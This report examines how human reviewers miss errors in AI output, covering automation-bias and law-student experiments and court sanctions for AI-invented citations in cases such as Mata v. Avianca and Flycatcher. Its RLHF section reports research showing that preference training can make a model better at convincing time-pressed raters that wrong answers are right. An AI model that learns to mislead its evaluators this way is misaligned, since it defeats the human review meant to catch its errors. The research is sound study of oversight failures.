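# When human reviewers miss errors in AI output: controlled studies and the court record

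## What it means to miss an error, and how studies measure it

Human review means that a person examines an AI system's output and decides whether it is good enough to use. Courts expect lawyers to do this before filing a brief, and AI developers pay people to do it during model training and testing. The review fails when the person approves output that contains an error, which can happen in different ways.

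On March 1, 2023, the New York lawyer Peter LoDuca signed and filed a court paper in *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger's injury suit against the airline. The paper cited several decisions that do not exist. His colleague Steven Schwartz had written it and taken the cases from ChatGPT. Judge Castel found that LoDuca had looked at none of the cited decisions before signing. LoDuca told the court he "was basically looking for a flow" and for large grammatical errors.

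In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) paid computer science and engineering students to judge whether programs written by a language model solved given problems. The students had ten minutes for each program and could run it on test cases they wrote themselves. One student marked a program correct after it passed all of the student's own tests, though it passed only 26.8% of the tests that came with the problem.

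The lawyer and the student were each responsible for catching errors in an AI system's output, and each approved something that looked right but was wrong. The student had done more checking, though. LoDuca would have found the problem in minutes if someone had made him look up his cases. Telling the student to test the program would have achieved nothing, because the student had already tested it.

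### Counting what gets through

An evaluator here is anyone who judges whether an AI output is correct or who must approve it before use. LoDuca counts as one even though he never opened ChatGPT. Under Rule 11 of the US federal rules of civil procedure, a lawyer who presents a paper to a court certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that its legal arguments have a basis in existing law or in a serious argument for changing it. *When Using AI Isn’t An Excuse* (2026), by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, reports that a federal judge in Brooklyn applied the same rule in October 2026 to a lawyer who admitted filing AI-found cases without confirming them.

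Researchers score evaluators against a gold label, the answer that a study treats as correct. For the student's task, a program counted as correct if it passed every test for its problem. Each problem had 34 tests on average, all written by people with no time limit. Wen and colleagues also ran a reading task, where the gold label was the answer that three to five untimed readers had settled on. Gold labels of this kind are good but not perfect, since a program can pass every test and still fail on a case that nobody thought to test. Invented citations are easier to settle because the only question is whether the court issued the decision.

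The comparison gives two rates. The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong outputs that evaluators accept, and the false rejection rate is the share of correct outputs that they reject.

The research literature has no settled names for the two mistakes a reviewer can make, accepting a wrong output and flagging a correct one, and the common term "false positive" can mean either. Wen and colleagues call the false acceptance rate the "false positive rate" because a positive verdict in their study is "this output is correct". In medicine, a positive result usually means that a test has found something, so a false positive is a false alarm. Sánchez (2026) uses the term this way in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical diagnosis, which reports that about 88% of the alerts from one hospital sepsis model were false positives. When reviewers are looking for errors, a false positive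 in this medical sense is a correct output flagged as wrong.

Researchers who study advice use other terms for these errors. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, define over-reliance as accepting incorrect AI advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) calls these "detrimental adherence" and "detrimental override". Studies can also measure the same term differently. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) considers only people whose first answer differed from the AI's, and measures over-reliance as the share of wrong-advice cases in which they switched to the AI's answer. That figure excludes anyone who made the same mistake unaided and then agreed with the AI, while a plain false acceptance rate includes them. From here on, this report uses "false acceptance" and "false rejection" in place of all these terms.

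### From a rate to a number of errors

Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are wrong, and evaluators reject 10% of the 900 correct ones. They accept the remaining 810. With a false acceptance rate of 30% they also accept 30 wrong outputs, so 30 of the 840 accepted outputs are wrong, or 3.6%. With a rate of 48% the figure is 48 of 858, or 5.6%. (The two rates are close to what Wen and colleagues measured for programs before and after a kind of training explained below: 29.6% and 47.9%.)

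If *w* is the share of outputs that are wrong, *a* the false acceptance rate and *r* the false rejection rate, then the share of accepted outputs that are wrong is *wa* / (*wa* + (1 − *w*)(1 − *r*)). The table keeps *r* at 10% and varies *w* and *a*.

| Wrong outputs per 1,000 | False acceptance rate | Wrong outputs accepted | All outputs accepted | Share of accepted outputs that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
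| 100 | 30% | 30 | 840 | 3.6% |
| 100 | 48% | 48 | 858 | 5.6% |
| 50 | 48% | 24 | 879 | 2.7% |
| 300 | 30% | 90 | 720 | 12.5% |

To judge harm from a false acceptance rate, a reader also needs to know how often the system errs. The row with 50 wrong outputs could describe a newer model that makes half as many mistakes, but ones that are harder to spot. Its evaluators miss a larger share of errors than those who miss 30%, yet its users still end up with fewer errors. In the row with 300 wrong outputs, the evaluators are fairly careful but the model is poor, and one in eight accepted outputs is wrong.

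The share of errors that reviewers accept is only a partial measure of harm. A wrong drug dose does more harm than a wrong date, and someone else later catches some of the errors that one person misses. Two weeks after LoDuca's filing, Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not find most of the cases it cited. The share also leaves out the harm of rejecting correct outputs, which evaluators do 90 times in every version of the example with 100 wrong outputs. An evaluator who rejected everything would have a false acceptance rate of zero but would be useless, because they would also reject every correct output.

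Court records don't provide enough information to calculate the share of errors that reviewers miss. Judges write about the invented citations that somebody discovered, and nobody has counted those that lawyers caught before filing.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion even when other available information contradicts it. The term comes from aviation research in the 1990s, when the psychologist Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier of NASA's Ames Research Center and their colleagues studied how people behave when a computer monitors the instruments for them. In *Automation*, a final report to NASA, Skitka separates two kinds of mistake. People make an omission error when they overlook a problem because the machine did not report it. They make a commission error when they follow the machine's wrong instruction without checking it, or despite what their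 other instruments show.

One of her experiments put 80 undergraduates through simulated flights with 100 events that called for a response, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half the students had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. The researchers made the aid miss six events and give wrong instructions on six other occasions. These 12 failures were planted errors, which are mistakes that researchers introduce on purpose so that they know exactly what a careful person should catch.

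The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges were always right, yet they followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. They also missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without an aid missed 0.18. On average, the students guessed that the aid announced about 81% of events, when it announced 94%, so overrating the aid does not explain their errors. The aid still helped overall, as students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it.

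It is less clear whether training helps. A 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concluded that automation bias affects both experts and novices and that training or instructions cannot prevent it. Skitka's follow-up experiment, with 144 students, was slightly more encouraging. Telling students that they must verify every instruction made no measurable difference. Students who learned about the two kinds of mistake and how to avoid them still made an average of 2.59 commission errors out of a possible six, compared with 3.84 under the ordinary training.

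People often use "automation bias" for any misplaced reliance on a machine, and *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) defines it about as broadly. The narrower meaning is more useful here because it excludes many false acceptances. LoDuca trusted a colleague of more than twenty-five years, not a machine. The student who passed the faulty program had no contrary information to ignore, since every test agreed with the program. Schwartz does fit the narrower definition, because he searched for one of the court decisions ChatGPT had supplied, could not find it, and let it go before the court anyway.

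### Three ways to run the experiment

Researchers mostly measure missed errors by recording what people do when they judge outputs against a gold label, receive advice that is wrong at random, or approve a draft with planted errors. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, argue that overreliance is a behavior rather than a feeling. Raees and Papangelis cite evidence that measures of trust are a poor guide to whether people rely on AI when they should.

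When people judge outputs against a gold label, as the programming student did, researchers can calculate both error rates directly from the data. The outputs can contain naturally occurring errors, meaning mistakes that the model made on its own, so evaluators face the kind of error they would meet in use. Researchers can also compare two models by giving the outputs of each to similar evaluators. But these evaluators know that judging is their whole job, so a high score is no evidence that a busy lawyer would check anything at all. The time limit, which the researchers choose, may also affect the result a good deal. The design also needs questions with definite answers. As Ibrahim and colleagues point out, a chatbot's reply can be partly correct or a matter of opinion, which makes a single verdict of right or wrong a poor fit.

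In experiments with wrong advice, participants do a task themselves, such as making a diagnosis, with an AI suggestion alongside. In a common version, they answer before and after seeing the suggestion, so researchers can see who changed their mind. Researchers randomly assign who gets bad advice, or which cases it appears in. Sánchez describes a trial in which one group of physicians could consult unaltered AI suggestions, while the other group's suggestions contained deliberate errors in three of six cases. If the second group does worse by more than chance would explain, the errors are the cause.

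Such an experiment cannot measure the rate of mistakes in ordinary work. In one mammogram study, the simulated AI was wrong in 12 of 40 test cases, far more often than systems in clinical use. According to Sánchez, the study is evidence that radiologists are susceptible to bad advice, but not of how much this matters in routine screening. The rate in an experiment could be too low or too high, since participants who keep seeing errors may grow suspicious, and those with no patient at stake may check less carefully. The participants and the AI may also differ from those in ordinary work. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices and seven used a simulated AI.

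Studies that ask participants to approve a draft come closest to what LoDuca was supposed to do. For example, a physician receives an AI-written reply to a patient, in which the researchers have planted a mistake, and must edit it or send it. Because the researchers know where the mistake is, they can count misses exactly, and every participant faces the same mistake. They don't have to tell participants to look for errors, so the misses can include participants who never checked the draft as well as those who checked it and overlooked the mistake. False rejections are harder to count, since a physician who rewrites a correct sentence may just prefer other wording. Planted mistakes may also be easier or harder to notice than the ones a model makes, and a handful of drafts gives at best a rough estimate of the miss rate.

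### How preference training passes on raters' mistakes

Evaluators' judgments also shape the models themselves. Preference training, which the technical literature calls reinforcement learning from human feedback or RLHF, has three steps:

1. People rate a model's outputs, often by picking the better of two answers to the same question.
2. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those ratings, because having people judge every output during training would cost too much.
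3. The original model produces many outputs, the reward model scores them, and the developers' training program adjusts the original model so that high-scoring kinds of output become more likely.

Correctness affects this training only through the raters' judgments. Wen and colleagues distinguish between whether an output is correct, whether a person short of time rates it as correct, and what score the reward model gives it. Training raises the score. If raters overlook subtle mistakes or favor assertive, long or flattering answers, the reward model learns the same tendencies from their ratings.

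If an output in the worked example earns one point whenever a rater accepts it, correct outputs average 0.9 points and wrong ones 0.3. On a problem the model cannot solve, all its answers are wrong, but some may be more convincing than others. If some way of writing wrong answers gets 48% of them accepted, those answers average 0.48 points, and training will make that way of writing more common, even if the model has no concept of deceiving anyone. Wen and colleagues use the term "U-Sophistry", short for "unintended sophistry", for this outcome, in which a model becomes better at convincing people of wrong answers although its developers did not aim for that.

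Preference training does not necessarily make people miss more errors. A reward model copies the raters imperfectly, and training may exploit faults that no person shares. Wen and colleagues mention a summarizing model, trained on an automatic score, whose summaries were barely readable and would have been rejected by any human reader. People are at risk only where they share the reward model's faults. Preference training may also make a model right more often, and a large enough gain can outweigh a higher false acceptance rate, as the row with 50 wrong outputs shows.

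## Court filings with invented citations

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist who teaches in Paris, keeps *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of decisions from courts and tribunals around the world in cases where invented material came to light. He began it in April 2025 after noticing how little data there was on AI systems inventing legal material. Robert reported in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026) that Charlotin had identified 2,334 cases by November 23, 2026.

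### What gets into the database

Charlotin's database includes a case only if a court or tribunal has found or implied that someone relied on invented material. An opponent's accusation is not enough, although Charlotin makes exceptions for some decisions in which AI use was suspected but never confirmed. Nearly every entry is therefore an error that someone caught after another person had let it through.

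The true number of filings with invented material must be higher. The Volokh Conspiracy's *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions* (2026), a post on a law professors' blog, gives three likely reasons: many invented citations go unnoticed, judges don't mention many of the others in their decisions, and most US decisions come from state trial courts, whose rulings rarely reach the commercial databases where Charlotin could find them.

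The most detailed breakdown comes from Vaquill, a company that sells legal data. It downloaded the database on October 12, 2026, when it held 2,184 cases. The United States accounted for 1,492 of them (68%). In 885 of the US cases (59%), the person who relied on the invented material had no lawyer, and 587 (39%) involved a lawyer. The rest involved judges, prosecutors, expert witnesses and others. Self-represented people are also the majority worldwide, according to *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026).

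The US share is a poor guide to where the problem is worst, because Charlotin finds US cases more easily than others. The barrister Matthew Lee keeps a separate count of UK cases, which reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October 2026 (Lee 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*). When the count stood at 38, he had traced 21 cases to self-represented people and 10 to lawyers (Lee, *AI Hallucinations and the Discipline of Legal Authority*).

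The table shows how the US cases built up. The columns for all cases and for lawyers have different cutoffs, because the first comes from Langham (2026), who wrote for a state bar association in late July, and the second comes from Vaquill's October download.

| Year | All US cases, to late July 2026 | US cases involving a lawyer, to October 12, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 11 | 4 |
| 2024 | 37 | 14 |
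| 2025 | 524 | 207 |
| 2026 so far | 668 | 361 |

In February 2026 the Fifth Circuit (2026), a US federal appeals court, wrote that the problem "shows no sign of abating". It may have started to abate since then. Charlotin's worldwide count fell from 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, and he had logged 117 in the fourth by late November. He attributes the decline mostly to better AI models and tools. He also told Robert that, all things considered, he doesn't think there are that many cases.

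The decline is probably smaller than it looks. Those four figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from before 2026. But the database had about 712 cases at the end of December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). If the quarterly figures go by the date of the decision, Charlotin added more than 200 of the older cases after 2025 ended, and he will presumably add more from recent months too. Decisions also lag the filings they concern. In the two US cases described next, the main sanctions rulings came about eight and nine months after the faulty filings, so the counts for late 2026 partly reflect what people filed early in the year.

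Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) summarizes a LawDistrict analysis of 3,609 documented errors. LawDistrict classed 53% as citations to cases that do not exist, 26% as misdescriptions of real cases, and 20% as quotations that do not appear in the decision. Anyone with access to a legal database can catch an invented case by searching for it, but they have to open the decision to catch a false quotation and read it to catch a misdescription.

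The AI system responsible is usually impossible to identify. Vaquill found a named tool in only 117 of the 587 US lawyer cases. About 57 of these mention ChatGPT or another GPT model, 14 mention Claude, and roughly 30 to 40 name a product sold to lawyers.

### Three rounds of AI review

On June 20, 2025, Steven Feldman, a New York lawyer practicing alone, filed a brief asking a federal court to dismiss a trademark suit against his client, Affable Avenue. The brief cited 60 cases, 14 of which did not exist. Judge Katherine Polk Failla later questioned him under oath about the filing, and her February 2026 opinion, *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC*, recounts his answers in detail.

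Feldman said he had located cases through Google and then put the brief through three rounds of review by AI programs. He ran some of the arguments through vLex, a legal research service with AI features, then used Paxton AI to check the citations, and finally ran the brief "through AI to check again". He agreed that he had not fully checked the citations himself. He could have done so at a bar association library, which had public accounts for Westlaw and Lexis, the two main commercial databases of US court decisions, but he told the judge he didn't have time to go.

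This episode is not a test of AI review. Feldman suggested that the checking programs had replaced good citations with false ones and that he had mistaken the changes for corrections. Failla found this account incoherent and believed only that an AI system had invented the cases. She added that even if it were all true, he would still have broken Rule 11 by citing cases he had not read. In either version, no person looked up the 14 cases before the brief reached the court.

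Joel MacMull found the errors within two days. He represented another defendant that was also asking the court to dismiss the suit, so he had no need to attack Feldman's brief. On June 22 he sent Feldman a list of at least 13 cited cases that did not exist and eight real ones that did not contain the words quoted from them. He had also noticed that the brief largely repeated its three-page introduction under another heading. Feldman asked MacMull to "run" a corrected version, which MacMull and the judge both understood as a request to check the citations for him. MacMull refused, and on June 26 he wrote to the court.

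By then Feldman knew that a judge would be reading his citations closely, and he still filed two more documents with false ones. His written explanation to the court attributed a sentence to *Mata v. Avianca* that is not in the decision. In an earlier order, Failla wrote that she became suspicious because the explanation was ornate, with a metaphor about an ancient stylus, while a letter he sent three days later was full of typing errors (Failla, 2025). She searched Google and found the sentence in an article about *Mata* on a law firm's website.

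In August, Feldman submitted a proposed reply brief that cited a nonexistent case, *Himmelstein v. Comcast*. He had meant a real New York decision with a similar name, which he had cited in an earlier letter to the court. MacMull caught this error too. Feldman claimed that this time he had checked every case by downloading it, but Failla concluded that he had taken the citation from an AI system and failed to verify it.

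Her main sanction was a default judgment against the client, Affable, so the company lost the case without a decision on its merits. In October 2026 she also ordered Feldman to pay MacMull $38,877.59 in fees and costs, according to the National Law Review (2026).

### A motion with several authors

Feldman's explanation had quoted, without credit, an article about the risks of ChatGPT in legal work on the website of the firm Goldberg Segalla. That same summer the firm was answering to an Illinois judge for a case that ChatGPT had invented.

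The law firm Goldberg Segalla was defending the Chicago Housing Authority against two families who said that lead paint in its apartments had injured their children. A jury awarded the families at least $24 million. On March 17, 2025, the firm asked the court to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. One of the cases it cited was *Mack v. Anderson*, supposedly a 2021 decision of the Illinois Supreme Court.

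At least two people at the firm could have discovered that the case did not exist. Danielle Malaty, the lawyer who had used ChatGPT for the research, said she had not checked the case because she hadn't thought ChatGPT could invent one, according to HeplerBroom's *Fake Law, Real Trouble*. Larry Mason, the lead lawyer, signed the motion without checking all of its citations, as the news site Beecher Local reported in *Judge* (2025). The sanctions order *Jordan v. CHA* (2025) describes a later filing in which the firm explained that several contributors had helped Mason prepare the motion.

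On May 20 the families' lawyers told the court that, as far as they could tell, *Mack* was an invented case. The firm conceded this on June 18 in a footnote, where it apologized and said an "exhaustive investigation" had traced the citation to one attorney. At a later hearing Mason said that *Mack* was the only fake citation in the motion. The families' lawyers kept looking and found at least 14 more errors, including quotations that did not appear in the cited decisions and misstated case outcomes.

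These 14 errors are more informative than *Mack* itself because they went unreported after the firm had been warned. However, there may not have been a careful check. The investigation may have focused on who had used ChatGPT, with nobody rereading the other authorities. If someone did recheck the citations but confirmed only that each case existed, they would have missed false quotations from real decisions.

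On December 5, 2025, Judge Thomas Cushing ordered Goldberg Segalla to pay $49,500 and Mason to pay $10,000. Malaty paid nothing, although she had added the invented case to the motion. The judge noted that the firm had already fired her over false citations in another matter. That matter involved a dozen invented citations in two filings, according to the ABA Journal's *Lawyer, law firm sanctioned for citing fake case in lead poisoning lawsuit*.

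### What lawyers did after a warning

Feldman was not the only lawyer to file more false citations after a warning that should have prompted closer checking. *Beyond the Mirage*, published by the New York State Bar Association, describes a foreclosure appeal in which the homeowner's lawyer cited six cases that did not exist. After the lender's lawyer pointed this out, the homeowner's side called the false cases citation or formatting errors and cited more of them. In a reply brief, the homeowner's side then admitted "a serious error" but included still more false cases. In total, the appeal papers contained 23 invented citations.

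In *Mata*, the lawyers at first stood by the cases they had cited when Avianca and the court challenged them. They submitted what they presented as copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written, according to Charlotin's entry. As a check, this relied on the same tool that had invented the cases. Judge Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. He also made them write to each judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion.

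Some lawyers recognized the error and hid it. Zachariah Crabill, a Colorado lawyer included in Vaquill's review of court orders, discovered before a hearing that his citations were false. He did not tell the court and falsely blamed a legal intern. In the Oregon case *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, lawyers deleted the invented cases from their filing but left in the statements of law those cases had supposedly supported. The court called this a coverup. The case also led to the largest sum Vaquill found against a US lawyer, $110,204.38.

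In these repeat filings, the lawyers had already received a specific warning and had only a short check left to do. They either skipped it or didn't want the answer, so it is hard to blame the filings on the difficulty of spotting fakes.

### Opponents and judges as a second check

In *Mata*, *Flycatcher*, the Chicago case and the foreclosure appeal, another party's lawyer found the invented citations first. When Feldman argued that MacMull's work had been unnecessary, Failla replied that courts depend on lawyers to point out each other's false citations, and that MacMull had saved the court substantial time. However, she cut MacMull's fee by 10%, mainly because Feldman had limited means.

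Opposing lawyers make good checkers because finding a false citation helps them win, and they have no draft of their own to defend. But they charge for their time, and many people have no lawyer. When neither side can afford one, the judge and the judge's staff may be the only readers able to tell a real decision from an invented one.

Checking citations takes courts a lot of work. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* reports that the judges in one appeal, *Whiting*, had to verify every citation after finding false ones. They ordered the lawyers responsible to pay more than $30,000 of the other side's legal fees, double costs, and a further $15,000 each.

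Judges do not always go that far, even when they suspect something. In January 2026 a federal court in Kansas warned a self-represented man, Robby Mendez, without establishing whether his brief contained any invented material. Charlotin, who was not involved in the case, notes in the entry that an automated checker he built then found at least two invented items and several misrepresentations.

### Invented material in judges' own orders

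Courts also miss some errors, which then appear in their rulings. In Mississippi, a federal judge issued a temporary restraining order against a state law that restricted teaching about diversity, equity and inclusion in public schools. According to Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026), the order cited a nonexistent appeals decision, misidentified the parties, quoted invented passages of the law and relied on declarations from people who were not real. The court later acknowledged that a law clerk had used a generative AI tool and that the draft should never have gone onto the record. It called the errors "clerical" and said they had not affected its core reasoning.

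As in *Mata*, one person used the AI system and another took responsibility for the result. The important difference is that the parties in Mississippi could read the order and object only after it was issued, whereas Avianca's lawyers could object to a false citation before the judge had relied on it.

In October 2026 the Fifth Circuit canceled a later injunction and sent the case to a different judge, partly because of the invented material. The judges also wrote that the lower court had "ignored and manipulated governing law", and that an objective observer might question its impartiality.

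Dechert also describes an Oklahoma state judge who drafted an order citing two nonexistent cases and told an investigator that he had used ChatGPT for research. In April 2026, a Quebec court annulled an arbitrator's award because it relied on nonexistent authorities. Charlotin counts four invented cases and one invented scholarly work in the award. The following month, Georgia's Supreme Court threw out a trial court's order in *Payne v. State* and suspended the offending lawyer from appearing before it for six months. The case involved two invented citations, and Charlotin lists both a prosecutor and a judge as having used AI.

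These rulings matter more than their small number suggests, because a court order binds people as soon as it takes effect and other lawyers may cite it. A brief, by contrast, is one side's argument, and the other side is expected to attack it. No one knows how many rulings contain unnoticed invented authorities, since the database includes a ruling only once another court has dealt with the problem or the error has come out some other way.

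### The reasons lawyers gave

Lawyers who explained their errors most often mentioned time, money, or trust in a tool or colleague. Feldman said he had been pressed for time. He had also given up a research subscription because of its cost, and he complained in a letter to the court that there was no free public copy of one decision he had meant to cite to check against (Feldman, 2025). The *Mata* lawyers blamed a research subscription that gave them limited access to federal cases.

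Malaty said she had trusted ChatGPT not to invent precedents. Feldman told Failla that when vLex gave him a full citation, he "trusted" it and did not check it separately. In *Mata*, LoDuca had relied on his colleague Schwartz. In the New York case *Superb Motors v. Deo*, a lawyer blamed the false citations on viruses and malware on his computer, and the judge fined him $1,500.

All of these people were explaining themselves to someone who could punish them, and they had legal reasons to prefer certain explanations. In the New York federal courts, a judge who raises the matter without a request from the other side must find bad faith before imposing sanctions. A lawyer who says "I didn't know it could do that" is denying bad faith, whether or not the statement is true. Apologizing also helps. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, the Fifth Circuit fined a lawyer $2,500 and said it would probably have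 been more lenient if she had been more forthcoming. The amounts are usually modest, but not always. Vaquill found a dollar figure in 158 of the 587 US lawyer cases, with a median of $3,000, and a professional sanction in 116.

Some explanations can be tested against what the lawyer did next. Feldman's shortage of time might explain the brief he filed in June, but it is a weak explanation for the false citation he filed in August. That was nearly seven weeks after MacMull's first email, and Feldman's own earlier letter contained a correct citation. His complaint about access also fails. Failla agreed that some decisions are hard to get without a subscription, but the one Feldman needed was officially reported, and several briefs in the case had already cited it correctly.

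Malaty's explanation is harder to judge. It could well be true, because it reflects badly on her: she admitted to skipping a check that every lawyer must make. Her false citations in the other case fit her account, but they would also fit a lawyer who rarely checked anything. A claim of ignorance becomes less believable as warnings accumulate. Pfefferkorn notes in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* that lawyers have kept filing invented cases despite court orders, formal ethics opinions and training courses.

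Failla answered the ignorance defense by saying that a lawyer who doesn't know a citation is false still acts in bad faith if he is aware that it very probably is false and avoids finding out. She thought Feldman had met that standard even before he filed his first brief.

At least one judge has excused a false citation because the lawyer trusted the tool it came from. In *Gharavi v. Google*, decided in January 2026, a lawyer's declaration cited a Wisconsin criminal case that did not exist. The lawyer had taken it from Bloomberg Law, an established legal research and news service, and the court found the error inadvertent and imposed no sanctions. Courts have been less forgiving about AI products, including those made for lawyers. In *Farris*, decided in April 2026, a lawyer admitted using Westlaw's CoCounsel, and the Sixth Circuit said that the risk of false citations remains even when the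 tool comes from a trusted legal publisher.

Lee, who has read hundreds of such cases from outside the UK, doubts that one explanation covers them all. He has seen real misunderstandings of what the tools can do, poor supervision, and pressure to produce something that looks authoritative. He thinks that in the most serious cases the lawyer or litigant may have meant to mislead the court.

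## Law students using AI tools, and whether a warning makes people check

Researchers running an experiment can examine every participant's work, including the papers without errors, which people counting court decisions cannot do. Law professors at the University of Minnesota and their colleagues have run two such experiments with students.

### Six assignments, two tools

*AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) compared students using either of two AI tools with students using none. One tool was Vincent AI from vLex, the research service that Steven Feldman said he had trusted for a full citation. Vincent uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which means it searches a legal database first and then has a language model write an answer from the text it found. The other tool, OpenAI's o1-preview, has no legal database to search. It is a reasoning model, which means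 it spends extra computation working through a problem before it answers.

Choi, Monahan and Daniel Schwarcz, a law professor at Minnesota, had already tested GPT-4 on law students. Their paper, *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, reported that the AI made students much faster but improved their legal analysis only slightly and inconsistently.

The new trial ran in October 2024 at the Minnesota and Michigan law schools, mostly with second- and third-year students. The March 2025 preprint, which is the source of the error counts below, had 127 participants. The published article has 137, according to *Is AI Accurate Enough for Legal Work?*, a guide from Clio, which now sells Vincent.

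Law360's *Newer AI Chatbots May Improve Law Student Performance* lists six assignments that resembled the work of a first- or second-year lawyer at a firm. Students analyzed a complaint and wrote an email to a client, a memo to a partner, a nondisclosure agreement, a motion to consolidate, and a letter about whether a non-compete clause could be enforced. A computer sorted the students into three groups that rotated through the tools, so each student did two assignments with Vincent, two with o1-preview, and two without AI. The researchers could then compare all three conditions on the same assignment.

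According to the trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry, *The Impact of Specialized AI tools for Lawyering Tasks* (2024), law professors rated each piece from 1 to 7 on accuracy, analysis, organization, clarity and professionalism, without knowing which tool the student had used. The quality score was the average of the five ratings. Students reported their own working times.

The hallucination counts in the table come from vLex's *Ready for Primetime* (2025), which quotes them from the preprint. The ranges for quality and time come from LawSites' *Another new study of legal AI shows some models can significantly improve* (2025). The rate per 100 assignments is based on 254 assignments in each condition, which is the total if all 127 students finished their work.

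| Condition | Hallucinations in submitted work | Per 100 assignments | Quality gain, in the four assignments that improved | Time saved, in five assignments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 4 | 1.6 | – | – |
| Vincent AI | 3 | 1.2 | 8–15% | 14–37% |
| o1-preview | 11 | 4.3 | 10–28% | 12–28% |

Students who used Vincent left about as many hallucinations in their work as students who had no AI, and students who used o1-preview left nearly three times as many. The no-AI work contained four hallucinations. Students may have misremembered a case or miscopied a citation, or somebody may have broken the rules and used a chatbot.

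The numbers are small, though. If o1-preview made no difference and hallucinations occurred independently, 15 of them would split at least as unevenly as 11 to 4 about 12% of the time. For the 11 to 3 split between the two AI tools, the figure is about 6%. If one careless student produced several of the 11, the evidence is weaker still. The researchers also registered the trial more than six weeks after it ended and did not list hallucinations as an outcome. The result for o1-preview is believable, given how often chatbots without a database invent cases, but this trial alone doesn't establish it.

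### What the students caught

The counts cover errors left in the finished work. Calculating a false acceptance rate would also require knowing how many errors the tools made.

The table doesn't show whether the students caught most of Vincent's errors or none of them. *Hallucination-Free* (2025) examined the raw output of AI research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which also retrieve legal sources, and found hallucinations in 17% to 33% of answers to what Clio describes as challenging queries. If Vincent had made one error in 17% of the 254 assignments, there would have been about 43 errors, and students who left only three would have removed more than 90% of them. But if Vincent made just three errors on these easier assignments, the students caught none.

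A database could help by giving the model real cases to write about, so it invents fewer, or by giving the student a source to open, so checking takes less time. The trial can't isolate the database's effect, because Vincent also ran on a different OpenAI model, GPT-4o, and supplied ready-made prompts.

Most of the improvement in scores was in clarity, organization and professionalism, although o1-preview also deepened the legal analysis in three assignments. These gains are not evidence that students checked more carefully. Neither tool consistently improved accuracy, and Law360 reports that Vincent lowered it in one assignment, so a low count of hallucinations did not guarantee accurate work. Clio's guide acknowledges that with a tool like Vincent, the main risk shifts from invented cases to real cases that the tool misdescribes or misapplies.

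Accuracy made up only a fifth of the quality score, so a memo that gained one point each on clarity, organization and professionalism but lost two on accuracy would score 0.2 points higher overall. This weighting is reasonable for grading students, but a court would not excuse a false citation because the text around it was well organized.

The researchers also read the work knowing who had used AI, and found the AI-assisted writing more polished and largely free of typos. This makes errors harder for the next reader to notice. Peter LoDuca, who was "looking for a flow" when he signed the *Mata* filing, would have had even less reason to question such a memo.

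### Starting with AI and finishing with it

The second trial tested whether using AI weakens a student's own understanding of a subject, which reviewers need in order to notice mistakes. Bednar, Cleveland and colleagues (2026) recruited about 100 second- and third-year students at Minnesota for *Artificial Intelligence and Human Legal Reasoning* and gave them Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The topic was servitudes on personal property, which are restrictions on an object that also bind its later owners.

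Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*, by a consultant who had commented on a draft of the paper, sets out the four tasks and their time limits:

1. Students had 75 minutes to read five sources and write a memo combining them into one statement of the rule. Half the students used Gemini and half worked without it.
2. They had ten minutes for six multiple-choice questions, without AI or the sources.
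3. They had 60 minutes to apply the rule to a new set of facts. They could look at their first memo but not use AI.
4. They had 20 minutes to revise that second memo, and this time everyone used Gemini.

In the first task, the researchers told the AI group to upload the sources, ask for a synthesis, and then read the sources to check it. Students were also supposed to ask follow-up questions about anything unclear. Schwarcz described these instructions in *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, a May 2026 podcast interview from the American Arbitration Association.

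The group with Gemini wrote first memos that were 50% to 70% better, according to the University of Minnesota Law School's *Research Insights*. The researchers had predicted that these students would understand the material less well once they lost the AI, but the two groups' comprehension scores were nearly equal, at 3.86 and 3.88 correct answers out of six, according to the Indian law firm Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas. The AI group then did better on the third task, where nobody had AI. That advantage disappeared when the researchers compared students whose first memos were equally good, so Schwarcz thinks the better memo gave students a clearer understanding of the law, which they kept.

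This is fairly good news for review, at least in the short term. Students who started with AI were no worse at judging a legal argument than those who had done all the reading and writing without it. Schwarcz still worries that years of AI use might harm a lawyer's skills, an effect a three-hour experiment can't measure, and he bans AI for his own first-year students.

The law firm also reports that students with AI left no more hallucinations than those without, and concludes that verification works when someone does it. That conclusion goes too far, because Gemini only had to summarize five documents it had been given. This leaves little room for inventing cases, so there may have been few, if any, hallucinations to catch.

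### How good memos got worse

The revision task went less well. Weak memos improved, with the lowest scorers gaining nearly two points, but many strong memos got worse, and some lost as many as eight points. Bednar and colleagues had expected the AI to improve everyone's work, though not equally.

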